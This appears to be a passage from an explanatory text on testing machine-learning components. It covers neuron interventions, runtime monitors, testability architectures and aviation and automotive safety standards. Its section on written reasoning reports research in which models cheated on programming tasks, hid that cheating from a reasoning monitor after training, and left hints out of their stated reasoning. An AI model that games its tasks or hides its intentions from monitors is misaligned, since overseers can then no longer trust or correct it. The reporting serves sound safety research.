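To find out whether an activation causes an output, a tester can change only that activation and run the rest of the network. In the two-neuron example, the input (2, 2) gives h₁ = 0, h₂ = 1 and an output of 1, which is wrong. Setting h₂ to 0 changes the output to 0, which is correct, so h₂ is responsible for the error on this input. The tester could also get 0 by setting h₁ to −1, but a ReLU neuron can never produce a negative number. An intervention can thus create a state that no input would produce, and the network's behaviour in that state may not show how it normally works.

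In real networks, many neurons may also share one function. When a tester switches one of them off, another part of the network may take over, leaving the output the same even though the neuron normally contributes to it. A change in the output is therefore stronger evidence about the neuron's role than no change.

In work published in March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They had identified patterns of activation that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced these with patterns for California, taken from a different request, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had worked out the state as an intermediate step, which the answer "Austin" alone couldn't show. They also reported that their method gave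 a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the requests they tried.

### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Testers can read it without training a probe, and it may include a plan that isn't visible in the answer. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported using one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and about 60% when it could see only the actions.

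A model's written reasoning can mislead because it is itself an output. The model computes each word from its activations, and nothing forces it to write down everything that influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed its answer to match the hint, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

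Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of its behaviour. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A developer who uses the reasoning to train a model therefore risks being unable to use it for testing, much like a developer who trains on the test images.

Testers can also intervene on the model's written reasoning, by deleting a step or inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that the effect on the answers varied widely from task to task. If the answer stays the same however the tester alters the reasoning, it probably didn't depend much on what the model wrote.

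## Design choices that keep a learned component testable

Testers can set only the inputs they can reach and read only the values a product exposes, and developers usually decide both long before the first test. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, asked practitioners to rate 30 qualities of a learned component by importance and by how hard they are to test. Testability was among the five most important, along with reliability, deployability, correctness and robustness. It was not among the five hardest or the five easiest to test. The difficulty rating concerns how hard it is to check whether a component is testable, not how hard the component itself is to test.

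The February 2026 paper relies on 22 complete responses from invited participants, so its ranking is only a rough guide. The participants put explainability among the five least important qualities, although a tester who can't find out why a component failed will struggle to get it repaired. They also rated explainability and interpretability among the five hardest qualities to test.

In software design, a "tactic" is a design decision that improves a particular quality of a system. In *On the Testability of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*, Sangwan, Badr and colleagues (2022) organise testing techniques by the level at which they work and explore design tactics that use them. A tactic can help at one level and do nothing at another. For example, an interface for feeding images straight into a pedestrian detector makes the model easier to test, but it won't show whether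 the car stops in time.

Indykov (2025), in *Towards systematic trade-off management for MLOps*, treats testability as part of maintainability and lists two tactics for it: componentization, which divides a system into separate parts, and containerization, which packages a program with the software it needs. Containerization also helps a tester run the program again under the same conditions. Indykov concludes that improving one quality with such tactics usually has side effects on others, so a more testable design is likely to be worse in some other respect.

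### A narrow operational design domain

Developers can reduce the number of tests by limiting the conditions in which they promise the component will work. Showing an error rate below 0.1% in every combination of ten three-valued factors takes about 177 million failure-free tests. If the developers restrict five of those factors to a single value, such as daylight and dry weather, 3⁵ = 243 combinations remain, and about 728,000 tests are enough. Wiesbrock demands that tests for learned systems cover everything essential and be statistically representative, and testers have a better chance of meeting both demands when there are fewer situations to test.

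Limiting the domain means that people can use the product less often and that the product has to detect when it leaves the domain. Written code can calculate the height of the sun from the time and the car's position, so a daylight limit is easy to check. SMIRK's domain also allows at most one pedestrian, but only the learned detector can count pedestrians. If it misses a second person, nothing signals that the car has left its domain. A limit is therefore most useful if the car can check it without the learned component.

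The makers also have to decide what the car does if rain starts halfway through a journey. It has to keep driving safely until the driver takes over or it finds a place to stop, so the test plan still has to include some driving in rain.

### Modules or a single network

Developers of automated cars disagree about how far to divide up the driving task. In a modular system, one part finds the objects around the car, another predicts how they will move, and a third plans a path. In an end-to-end system, a single network turns sensor data directly into steering and acceleration.

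Splitting a system into modules lets a tester read and set the values passed between them. If a modular car fails to brake for a person 70 metres ahead, an engineer can check the radar distance, then the detector's boxes, then the planned path, and start with the first one that is wrong. The engineer can also replace a module's output with the right answer. When researchers gave the small indoor car's modular system the true positions of the obstacles, the failures stopped. This located the problem in perception without anyone inspecting the network's neurons.

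Tesla gave up this advantage knowingly. In a talk in October 2025, transcribed as *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the company used to work on a modular system because it was "so much easier to debug". He gave three main reasons for abandoning it:

- Programmers can't easily write down what people want from a driver. One of his examples is a car on a two-way road that has to choose between a large puddle and the empty oncoming lane. A person sees at once that the oncoming lane is fine, but a formula that weighs a puddle against a possible head-on collision is hard to get right.
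- Information gets lost between perception and planning.
- A single network takes a predictable time to compute its answer, whereas the running time of branching code varies.

The second reason, and the strongest argument against modules, is that one module can discard uncertainty that the next one needs. Suppose a detector reports only people it finds with a confidence of at least 50%, and it sees something at the roadside that has a 40% chance of being a person. It reports nothing to the planner. If the penalty is 1 for slowing down unnecessarily and 100 for failing to slow for a person, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 100 = 40 for driving on and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for slowing down. The car should slow down, but the planner can't work this out without the probability. Developers could pass the probability on, but Elluswamy considers it really hard to carry such uncertainties through an entire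 system.

End-to-end training also changes what the early layers learn. Elluswamy, in a post quoted in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, points out that gradients flow from the controls back to the sensor inputs. Training a detector separately may penalize every missed person equally, whereas training that also accounts for the resulting driving can give more weight to a person in front of the car than to one on a balcony.

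Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, argues against a pure end-to-end design. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it warns that nobody can easily understand how such a system reaches its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on such systems introduces risks because even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

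The two companies are closer than this exchange suggests (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Like Tesla, Waymo has moved from specialised modules, which it calls "modular spaghetti", to a few large models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that can be trained end to end and whose parts exchange embeddings, which are long lists of learned activations. The system also produces a compact list of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses this list to check the car's plans, run simulations and evaluate the driving. Whether a car needs such a list and a separate check based on it is still disputed.

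*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that companies still mostly deploy modular systems because questions remain about how to explain and verify end-to-end ones, though designs between the two are emerging in industry. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) counts having fewer components as an advantage of end-to-end systems. A tester has fewer interfaces to check in such a system, but can learn less from each failure.

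The companies' own evidence doesn't show which design is easier to test. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers, but that figure reflects the sensors, the maps and the choice of roads as well as the architecture. Both companies are defending products they sell, and neither account compares how quickly engineers found faults under the two designs.

### Whether an inspection output shows the reason for a decision

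To address the debugging problem, Elluswamy has the driving network produce other outputs besides control actions. Engineers can prompt it to report objects, traffic lights and road boundaries, or ask it in plain language why it made a decision. He says this helps to interpret the network and gives some guarantees about safety. He also says that only the control actions matter in the car and everything else is "auxiliary".

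An output that the car doesn't use can be right even when the car acts for a different reason. For example, a very small network might have two neurons in its last shared layer, with h₁ responding to people and h₂ to the brake lights of the car in front. The inspection output depends on h₁, and the braking output depends on h₂. In the training data, the car in front usually brakes when there is a person in the road, so both neurons are active together and both outputs are right.

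| Scene | h₁ | h₂ | Inspection output | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the road, car in front braking | 1 | 1 | Person | Yes |
| Person in the road, no car in front | 1 | 0 | Person | No |
| Empty road, car in front braking | 0 | 1 | Nothing | Yes |

A tester who has seen only the first scene will conclude that the car brakes for people, but the second scene shows that it doesn't. Researchers call this kind of error causal confusion, and qwagrox also uses brake lights to illustrate it.

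A tester can look for the problem by choosing scenes in which the two explanations predict different behaviour, or by changing h₁ and seeing whether the brakes respond. In a strictly modular system, the planner receives only the list of objects, so the tester can delete the person from the list and see exactly how the planned path changes. Waymo's design lies in between, because its parts exchange embeddings as well as objects. A person missing from the list might therefore still affect the planned path, and one on the list might not.

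Neither Elluswamy's talk nor Waymo's two posts give the share of scenes in which removing a person changes both the inspection output and the driving. Until someone publishes that figure, an inspection output is a good source of hypotheses about a failure but weak evidence of its cause. The plain-language explanations have the same weakness as a language model's written reasoning. The object list is stronger evidence where a safety check relies on it, because an error in the list then affects what the check does.

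### Interfaces for injecting inputs and faults

Garousi and colleagues found that a component tends to be easier to control if it accepts inputs in several ways. They also report that close coupling between components makes control harder, and they describe adding code to a component so that testers can set and read more of it.

The most useful place for such an interface is often at the learned component's output. If a tester wants to know whether a car copes with nine missed detections in a row, testing through the camera would mean finding or creating images that fool the detector nine times running. At the detector's output, the tester can delete nine consecutive bounding boxes and watch what the tracker and the brakes do. The tester can also delay the boxes, move them half a metre or add a person who isn't there.

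In an end-to-end network, a tester can overwrite the activations, but nobody knows which values represent "a person at 40 metres". The best available method is to record the activations from one scene and insert them into another, which limits the tester to scenes already recorded.

Injected faults can also be unrealistic. Real misses tend to cluster, so the tester needs to delete boxes in a pattern based on data about real misses, rather than at random. The interface is also a security risk, since anyone who gains access to it can remove a pedestrian from the car's detections. The makers will want to disable it in the cars they sell, and will then have to show that disabling it doesn't change anything else.

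### Logs and exact replay

A failure on the road happens once, so engineers depend on what the car recorded. They can compare records from different sensors only if the sensors' clocks are synchronised. If the camera's clock is a tenth of a second behind the radar's, then at 70 km/h their measurements of a person's distance will appear to differ by 1.9 metres, even if both sensors are working perfectly. SMIRK's detector has to locate people to within 50 centimetres, a distance the car covers in 26 milliseconds. The clocks must therefore agree to well within 26 milliseconds before a log can show whether the detector met the requirement.

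With the original images, the parameter file and the contents of any memory, engineers can rerun a failure and read values that nobody recorded at the time. They can also check whether a later version still fails. Elluswamy describes how Tesla does this with a simulator that generates video. In one case, the car had driven rather close to a pedestrian. When engineers reran the situation with a newer network, it steered the car aside much earlier, as soon as the person emerged from behind a parked car. He prefers such reruns to just collecting new miles because they show directly whether old problems are gone. For a whole driving system, the result also depends on how well the simulator reproduces the scene once the car leaves its original path.

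The main drawback is the amount of storage needed. Tesla's cars have up to eight cameras with five megapixels each. At ten colour images a second, that comes to 8 × 5,000,000 × 3 × 10 = 1.2 billion bytes a second, or 4.3 terabytes an hour, before compression. Compression reduces this greatly, but the usual methods alter pixel values slightly, so a replay may no longer give the same result. Makers can store only the moments around unusual events, as Tesla does when it collects training data, but they have to decide in advance what counts as unusual. A list of objects takes up far less space than the images, so a modular car can keep a much longer record of what its planner received.

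### Simpler models

Logs and interfaces help testers work with a component they can't read, but for some tasks developers can choose a component that testers can read. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin described a learned model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. She reported that it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use.

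A tester can see from these rules that the prediction changes between the ages of 20 and 21, and can test both sides of the boundary. Everyone within a group gets the same prediction, so one test shows what the model does for all of them. A reader can also object to the use of sex as a factor before anyone runs a test. The tester still needs statistical analysis of data about real people to find out whether the predictions are right.

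Rudin argues that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones when the inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as age. Pixels are not meaningful in this way, so readable rules for recognising pedestrians would make many more errors. Rule-based models, which Indykov lists as a tactic for explainability, can still be useful later in the system, for example to decide what to do with the boxes that a detector draws around pedestrians.

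Making a network smaller is a different kind of simplification. The ACAS Xu networks are small enough for a computer to prove properties of them, but they are no easier for a person to read than a large network.

### Runtime monitors

Developers who need a complex model can put written code around it. One option is a runtime monitor, a separate part that watches the component in operation and intervenes or raises an alarm when the component crosses set limits. Engineers sometimes call the monitor a safety cage if it can block or replace the component's output.

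A monitor can shift part of the safety argument from the network to ordinary code. Consider a car whose speed a network controls, with a monitor that reads the distance to the nearest object from the radar. The car needs a stopping distance of

s = v·r + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, r is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 19.4 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, s is 3.9 + 31.4 = 35.3 metres. The monitor ignores the network and brakes fully as soon as the distance falls to s plus a small margin.

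A few lines of code are enough for this, and a programmer can prove that the car will stop in front of any stationary object, whatever the network does. The proof assumes that the radar reports the object in time, that the delay is at most 0.2 seconds, and that the brakes achieve the stated deceleration. Engineers can test all three assumptions with established methods, and retraining the network does not invalidate the proof.

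The monitor can't protect a person who steps into the road 20 metres ahead, because the car can no longer stop in time. It also doesn't catch errors within its limits, such as driving at 30 km/h on a motorway. The monitor can also cause harm. Radar picks up metal signs and drain covers, and a car that brakes hard for each of them will eventually be hit from behind. SMIRK uses a camera as well as a radar so that it brakes only for pedestrians, but this makes its safety depend on the learned detector again.

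The errors a monitor can catch also depend on where it gets its information. SMIRK's Rule Engine examines the pedestrians that the detector reports, so it can cancel braking for a person who seems to be flying but can't start braking for a person the detector missed.

A separate layer in Waymo's cars checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo describes this layer as "AI-based" and says it includes techniques such as reinforcement learning. Engineers may be able to prove that a written limit in the layer works correctly, but wherever a learned part decides how the limit applies to a scene, the layer needs the same kind of statistical testing as the system it checks.

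#### Detection and false-alarm rates

Some monitors check whether an input differs from the training data. In 2017 Shiyu Liang and colleagues tested such monitors on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs from a different collection as the foreign images. They set each monitor to wrongly reject 5% of ordinary images. A monitor that relied on the network's confidence score missed 34.7% of the foreign images, while their own method, ODIN, missed 4.3%. However, they had used sample foreign images to choose ODIN's settings, and a carmaker can't collect samples of everything a car will encounter.

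Detection is harder when the monitor has to predict actual failures. Andrea Stocco and colleagues reported in 2020 that their monitor predicted up to 77% of a simulated car's crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds in advance.

At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means 1,800 false alarms an hour. If the monitor acted only after five alarms in a row, and if false alarms were independent, it would act on false alarms about once every 89 hours. In practice, false alarms cluster, so this would happen more often. Waiting for the fifth alarm also takes 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 70 km/h travels 7.8 metres.

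Rare failures cause a similar problem for monitors of language models. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built would catch about 97 of the 100 deceptive replies in a set of 100,000, but they would also flag 999 honest ones. Someone would have to read all the flagged replies, and only about 9% of them would be deceptive.

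All these rates come from laboratories, which is typical. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated the monitor in live use. One reason is that in live use there is often no way to check which answers were right. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers therefore watch for changes in the inputs or the predictions instead. These changes are an imperfect substitute because, for example, the first snow of winter changes every image whether or not the detector finds fewer people.

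### Isolability and the Joint Testability Architecture

To learn from a test, engineers must produce the right situation, see what happened and identify the cause, and a weakness in any one of these can make the others useless. In *JTA* (August 2026), Xue, Wang and Wang proposed the Joint Testability Architecture, a way to find such weaknesses. For each critical scenario, they separately rate controllability, observability and isolability, which is how readily a tester can tell which of several possible causes produced a failure.

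Engineers first write a contract for the scenario. It states, among other things, what they have to be able to set, what evidence they need for a verdict and which causes they have to tell apart. They then compare these required points with the ones that the system exposes:

capability of the system = required points that it exposes / all required points

They calculate this ratio for each of the three properties. The test equipment gets its own three scores. Its controllability, for example, is the average of how often it succeeds in producing the scenario, how consistently it repeats it and how precisely it controls the timing. For each property, the joint score is the lower of the two:

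joint score = min(system, test equipment)

Xue and colleagues use the minimum because neither good equipment nor a good connection helps without the other. Each joint score has to reach a threshold set in the contract. If any score falls short, the scenario is a "blind spot".

#### A worked case

In one scenario, a child walks into the road at dusk and a car with a learned detector has to brake. The contract requires ten control points, such as the child's speed and the height of the sun, and the testers can set nine of them. It also requires ten evidence points, of which the car records four: the camera image, the radar reading, the car's speed and the brake command. The car doesn't record the detector's boxes, their confidence scores, the time to collision, the verdicts of two monitors or a common timestamp.

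The car's controllability is 9/10, or 90%, and its observability is 4/10, or 40%. Xue and colleagues rate a score as high from 80%, medium from 50% and low below that, but a missing critical point makes the rating low whatever the percentage. If the missing control point isn't critical and the test equipment is perfect, joint controllability is high and joint observability is low. If both ratings must be at least medium, the scenario fails because of its low observability. Averaging the two scores would give 65%, a medium rating, and the scenario would appear to pass.

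Adding the tenth control point wouldn't change the verdict. The common timestamp would raise observability to 5/10, which counts as medium only if none of the points still missing is critical. The detector's boxes are surely critical, so the car should record those first.

The missing evidence also affects isolability. If the car fails to brake, the detector may have missed the child, the time to collision may have been wrong, a monitor may have rejected the detection, or the brakes may have failed to respond to the command. These four causes form six pairs. Testers can use the record of the brake command to tell the last cause from the other three, but not to tell those three apart. Xue and colleagues score a pair 1 if testers can tell the causes apart directly, ½ if they need combined evidence or precise timing, and 0 if they can't tell them apart. An exact replay of the images and radar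 readings might raise the three unresolved pairs from 0 to ½.

#### The ArduPilot analysis

Xue and colleagues illustrated their method on ArduPilot, open-source flight software for drones, whose rules programmers wrote by hand. They chose three emergencies in which the software should take protective action, such as landing. In the first, the drone loses its radio control link. In the second, the regular signal from the ground station stops. In the third, the drone's estimate of its own position and motion becomes unreliable. Each cell gives the rating for the flight software first and the test equipment second:

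| Emergency | Controllability | Observability | Isolability | All at least medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link lost | High, high | High, medium | Medium, medium | Yes |
| Ground station silent | High, high | High, medium | Medium, low | No |
| Position estimate unreliable | Medium, low | High, medium | Low, low | No |

Testers can easily interrupt the ground station's signal. But the log doesn't connect the drone's reaction to the signal count and the state of the link, so testers can't tell a real interruption from an error in the test tool. Xue and colleagues recommend recording all three together. For the third emergency, testers can't set the strength, duration and timing of a disturbance separately, and the existing replay tools make it hard to add a new disturbance to a recorded flight.

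The researchers gave the third emergency a weight of 1.5 and the others a weight of 1, so the share of adequately testable scenarios is 1 / 3.5 = 28.6%. This number depends heavily on a few judgements. If they had rated the test equipment's isolability in the second emergency as medium, the share would have been 2 / 3.5 = 57.1%. They assigned the ratings by examining the code and the existing test tools, and they haven't yet shown that their recommended changes improve testing.

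Xue and colleagues didn't test the method on learned components. The required and exposed points apply easily to the interfaces around a detector, as in the case of the child at dusk, but isolability applies less easily. Programmers can make flight software record a code for why it changed mode, but a detector has no such reason to record. The method can therefore show that the detector missed the child, but not whether the cause was too few children at dusk in the training data, wrong labels or an image that was too dark.

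## What safety standards ask of tests on learned components

Makers of safety-critical products also test them to convince others, such as an aviation authority or a customer. Safety standards describe the evidence they can expect. The main software standards assume that programmers wrote the code, and two of their central requirements, tracing and code coverage, reveal little about a neural network.

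### Tracing and coverage in written software

DO-178C is the standard for software in aircraft. The American standards body RTCA published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. It sets the amount of work according to the worst effect an error could have:

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Code coverage that the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | MC/DC, where each condition must be shown to affect the decision |
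| B | Hazardous | Every decision with both outcomes |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | None |

At levels A to C, engineers link every requirement to more detailed requirements and then to lines of code. For SMIRK's alarm, they would link "raise the alarm below four seconds" to "divide the distance by the closing speed", and then to the line that does the division. They would also link a test at 70 metres to the same requirement.

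Measuring coverage also checks these links, starting from the code. The tests come from the requirements, so if no test has run a line of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there. Engineers can therefore find functions that aren't in the requirements.

ISO 26262 is the counterpart for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its 2018 edition has four levels, from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D, for which it highly recommends both branch coverage and MC/DC. Engineers choose the level from the severity of the possible harm, how often the dangerous situation arises, and "controllability". Here, controllability means how easily the driver or other people can avoid the harm, not the tester's control over a test.

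### Where the links break in a neural network

No specific code gives SMIRK's detector its required accuracy of 93%, because the code that runs the network is generic. That code meets the requirement to compute the output of each layer, but none of its lines can be linked to pedestrians.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers can't interpret the weights well enough to link them to requirements either. A single test case can bring structural coverage to 100%, so coverage no longer exposes unwanted functions. For example, the horse classifier that relied on a source tag used the same lines of code for the tag as for everything else.

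DO-178C remains useful for the code that runs the network. Developers usually train the network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller computer in the aircraft, and this conversion can change its outputs. Suppose they store each weight, which lies between −1 and 1, as one of 256 evenly spaced values. The values are 2/255 = 0.0078 apart, so rounding changes a weight by up to 0.0039. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs of size 1, the sum could be off by 3.9 if all the errors had the same sign. If the errors were random, it would typically be off by about 0.07.

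The original model is an excellent oracle for testing the converted one, because testers can run the same inputs through both and compare the outputs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires developers to document every conversion and show that it doesn't degrade the model's behaviour.

The same guidance replaces the link from requirement to code with a record of how each model was made, from the raw data through preparation and training to the delivered version. An engineer can use this record to find out which labels were used to train a faulty detector, but usually not which of them caused a particular error.

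### Cars: harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. If a detector misses a person in fog while every chip and line of code works as designed, applying the standard may reveal no fault to correct. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of harm under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying on emergency braking instead of watching the road.

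SOTIF engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances, such as low sun, that turn a design weakness into dangerous behaviour. For each condition they find, they improve the function or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to argue that few dangerous situations remain undiscovered.

The Good–Turing formula can help with that argument. Suppose testers sort 10,000 independent encounters into types, and 12 types appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 12 / 10,000 = 0.12%. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the new type would be, and it depends on how finely the testers divide encounters into types.

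ISO 21448 requires makers to set acceptance criteria, for example that the car must hit no more pedestrians per hour than a careful human driver would. Makers then derive a validation target, such as a number of hours of testing. The standard offers methods and examples for choosing these values but leaves the choice to them.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both car standards to AI. It defines a separate life cycle for data sets, with requirements, design, verification and maintenance. For example, a team that wants its car to brake for everyone in the road would require the training and test data to include seated people, and would check the data for this before training. The team also has to write an assurance argument, which explains why the evidence is sufficient. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard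 but later has to convert into one, revise or withdraw.

### Aviation: learning assurance

EASA has set out its expectations for machine learning in a series of concept papers. Their central idea is learning assurance, which is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new inputs. EASA classifies systems by the human's role: Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

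EASA expects the learned component to have its own operational design domain (ODD). According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), developers must also use the ODD to decide which data they need and how to gather and prepare them. For example, if a landing system is meant to work in rain, the ODD includes rain, and the data team must collect data from rainy approaches in suitable proportions.

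Developers must then measure performance on independent data and state a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the model may do on new inputs. Suppose the tester draws n examples at random from the conditions of use, and none of them played a part in training or in choosing the model. With 95% confidence,

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

For 10,000 examples, the added term is 1.2 percentage points.

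A bound based on the training data is harder to obtain, because the optimiser chose the parameters to suit those data. The simplest version allows for every network that the optimiser could have chosen. With P parameters of 32 bits each, there are 2³²ᴾ possible networks, and the added term for N training examples becomes

√((32P · ln 2 + ln 20) / 2N)

For a million parameters and 100,000 examples, the bound is about 10.5, or 1,050 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the bound is useless. Researchers have found tighter bounds, but a large set of fresh test examples is usually more informative. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that developers typically combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis.

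EASA also distinguishes between explanations for engineers, who need them to find errors, and explanations for pilots and other users. EASA expects additional safety measures when engineers can't fully understand the model's internal logic. Makers must record operational data to monitor the system and investigate accidents.

The concept papers limit which functions can use machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only components below levels A and B, trained offline on labelled examples, because of limited experience and a lack of accepted methods. The amount of testing needed is another reason for caution. Authorities generally expect failures with major effects to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours, and those with hazardous effects less than once in 10 million. Showing these rates by failure-free testing alone would take about 300,000 and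 30 million hours respectively.

The car standards have no comparable ceiling, and cars with learned pedestrian detectors are already on the road.

#### ED-324 / ARP6983

EUROCAE and the engineering organisation SAE International are jointly writing a standard for learned components in aircraft and air traffic control. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. Its basic unit is the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. Developers define requirements for this unit, prepare the data, train and verify the model, and then follow DO-178C for the software that implements it. They must check that the model still performs as well after integration, since separate checks of the hardware and software can't establish this.

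SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that stops at level C and covers only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service. The first issue leaves out information security and human factors. An initial ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and the supporting information and example uses expected in mid-2027.

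### General standards for testing AI

*Overview of testing AI systems*, which ISO and IEC published under the number ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, applies the existing series of software-testing standards to AI. Testers who follow it start by listing the risks, estimating how likely and how serious each one is, and choosing a response. If a detector may have learned from too few foggy images, they might check how well the data represent fog and then test the model separately in fog. For some risks, a contingency plan is a better response than a test.

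Data quality testing and model testing come between unit and integration testing. Code-coverage techniques still apply to unit tests, which examine the code below the model. Organisations that claim to follow the document must also use the processes and documentation of the older series.

ISO/IEC considers it essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically in operation. Repeating them is most useful when the model has changed or the testers have new data, because a detector with fixed parameters will normally give the same answers to the same images a year later, even if the streets have changed.

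The older *Software and systems engineering* (ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, 2020) calls the lack of a test oracle the main challenge in testing AI. It includes six coverage measures for neural networks, among them neuron coverage. Some of the strongest evidence against neuron coverage appeared in the same year or later, so testers shouldn't take its inclusion as a recommendation. ISO and IEC began a periodic review of the document in October 2025.

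The ETSI report on testing machine learning, TR 103 910, gives the widest range of practical advice. It covers eight quality criteria, including correctness, robustness and explainability, and eleven test methods, from reviews to adversarial attacks. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, developed it with the University of Göttingen and the German network regulator, according to the institute's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*. ETSI's *MTS AI Working Group* describes related work on continuous auditing, which would keep checking a product's conformity rather than assess it once before release.

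### What the documents require, and which rules bind

| Document | Data | ODD | Performance evidence | Access to internals | Logging and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Brief advice on machine learning in an annex | Search for triggering conditions | Targets that the maker sets and justifies | No specific requirement | Field monitoring after release |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Data-set life cycle, from requirements to maintenance | Basis for the range of inputs | Measurable requirements and an assurance argument | One possible source of evidence | Field monitoring and reassessment |
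| EASA concept papers | Checks on completeness, accuracy and labels | Separate ODD for the component | Independent test data, generalisation bound, robustness | Explanations for engineers and users | Recording for monitoring and accident investigation |
| ED-324 draft | Collection, preparation and division into data sets | Part of the component's requirements | Verification of the model and again after integration | Explainability among the concerns that led to it | Mainly a matter for other rules |
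| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Separate level of data quality tests | Intended context of use | Model tests chosen by risk | Specialist coverage measures | Periodic repetition of model tests |
| ETSI TR 103 910 | Data and labels as test items | Tests weighted by how often conditions occur | Statistical measures of correctness, robustness and bias | Explainability as a quality criterion | Tests during operation |

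None of the six documents is law. Even DO-178C is formally just one accepted way to comply with aviation rules, though in practice few makers would choose another.

Car makers in the EU must meet type-approval rules, which include United Nations Regulation No. 152 on emergency braking. The regulation prescribes track tests with a pedestrian dummy and sets the highest permitted impact speed for each test speed. These limits are a clear pass mark for the whole car in a few situations, whether or not it uses machine learning.

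In aviation, guidance can become binding for a single project through special conditions, which are requirements for novel features that existing rules don't cover. EASA already applies its first two concept papers this way. It is also preparing general rules, and in November 2025 it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

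The guidance is also still changing. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, and took comments on it until 12 August.

### A neural network that recommends a cruising altitude

Unlike EASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first works with individual applicants to decide what evidence is needed, and plans to standardise later. One early applicant was Collins Aerospace, with a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power.

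Collins chose the function because an error would do little harm. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the software is at level D. The existing algorithm could also give testers an expected result for each input, much like the ACAS Xu table. Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the function was nothing new and that the aim was to try out the certification process (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The work with the FAA took more than a year.

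Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Collins defined the intended use, the network's design and its ODD.
2. It documented where the training data came from, how it had selected them, and how it had trained the network.
3. It supplied test results on accuracy, reliability and the criteria for the advisory function.
4. The FAA and Collins agreed how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper that applies to several equipment standards.

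Being only a small part of a larger program did not lower the network's assurance level. The rest of the safety argument relies on the pilot's role and on conventional assurance for the surrounding software and hardware.

The case shows that an authority can accept test evidence for a learned component under existing rules, but not how much evidence is enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues give neither the network's error rate nor the number of tests. One of them, Darren Cofer, works for Collins. The agreement covers the method of showing compliance, not approval of a finished product.

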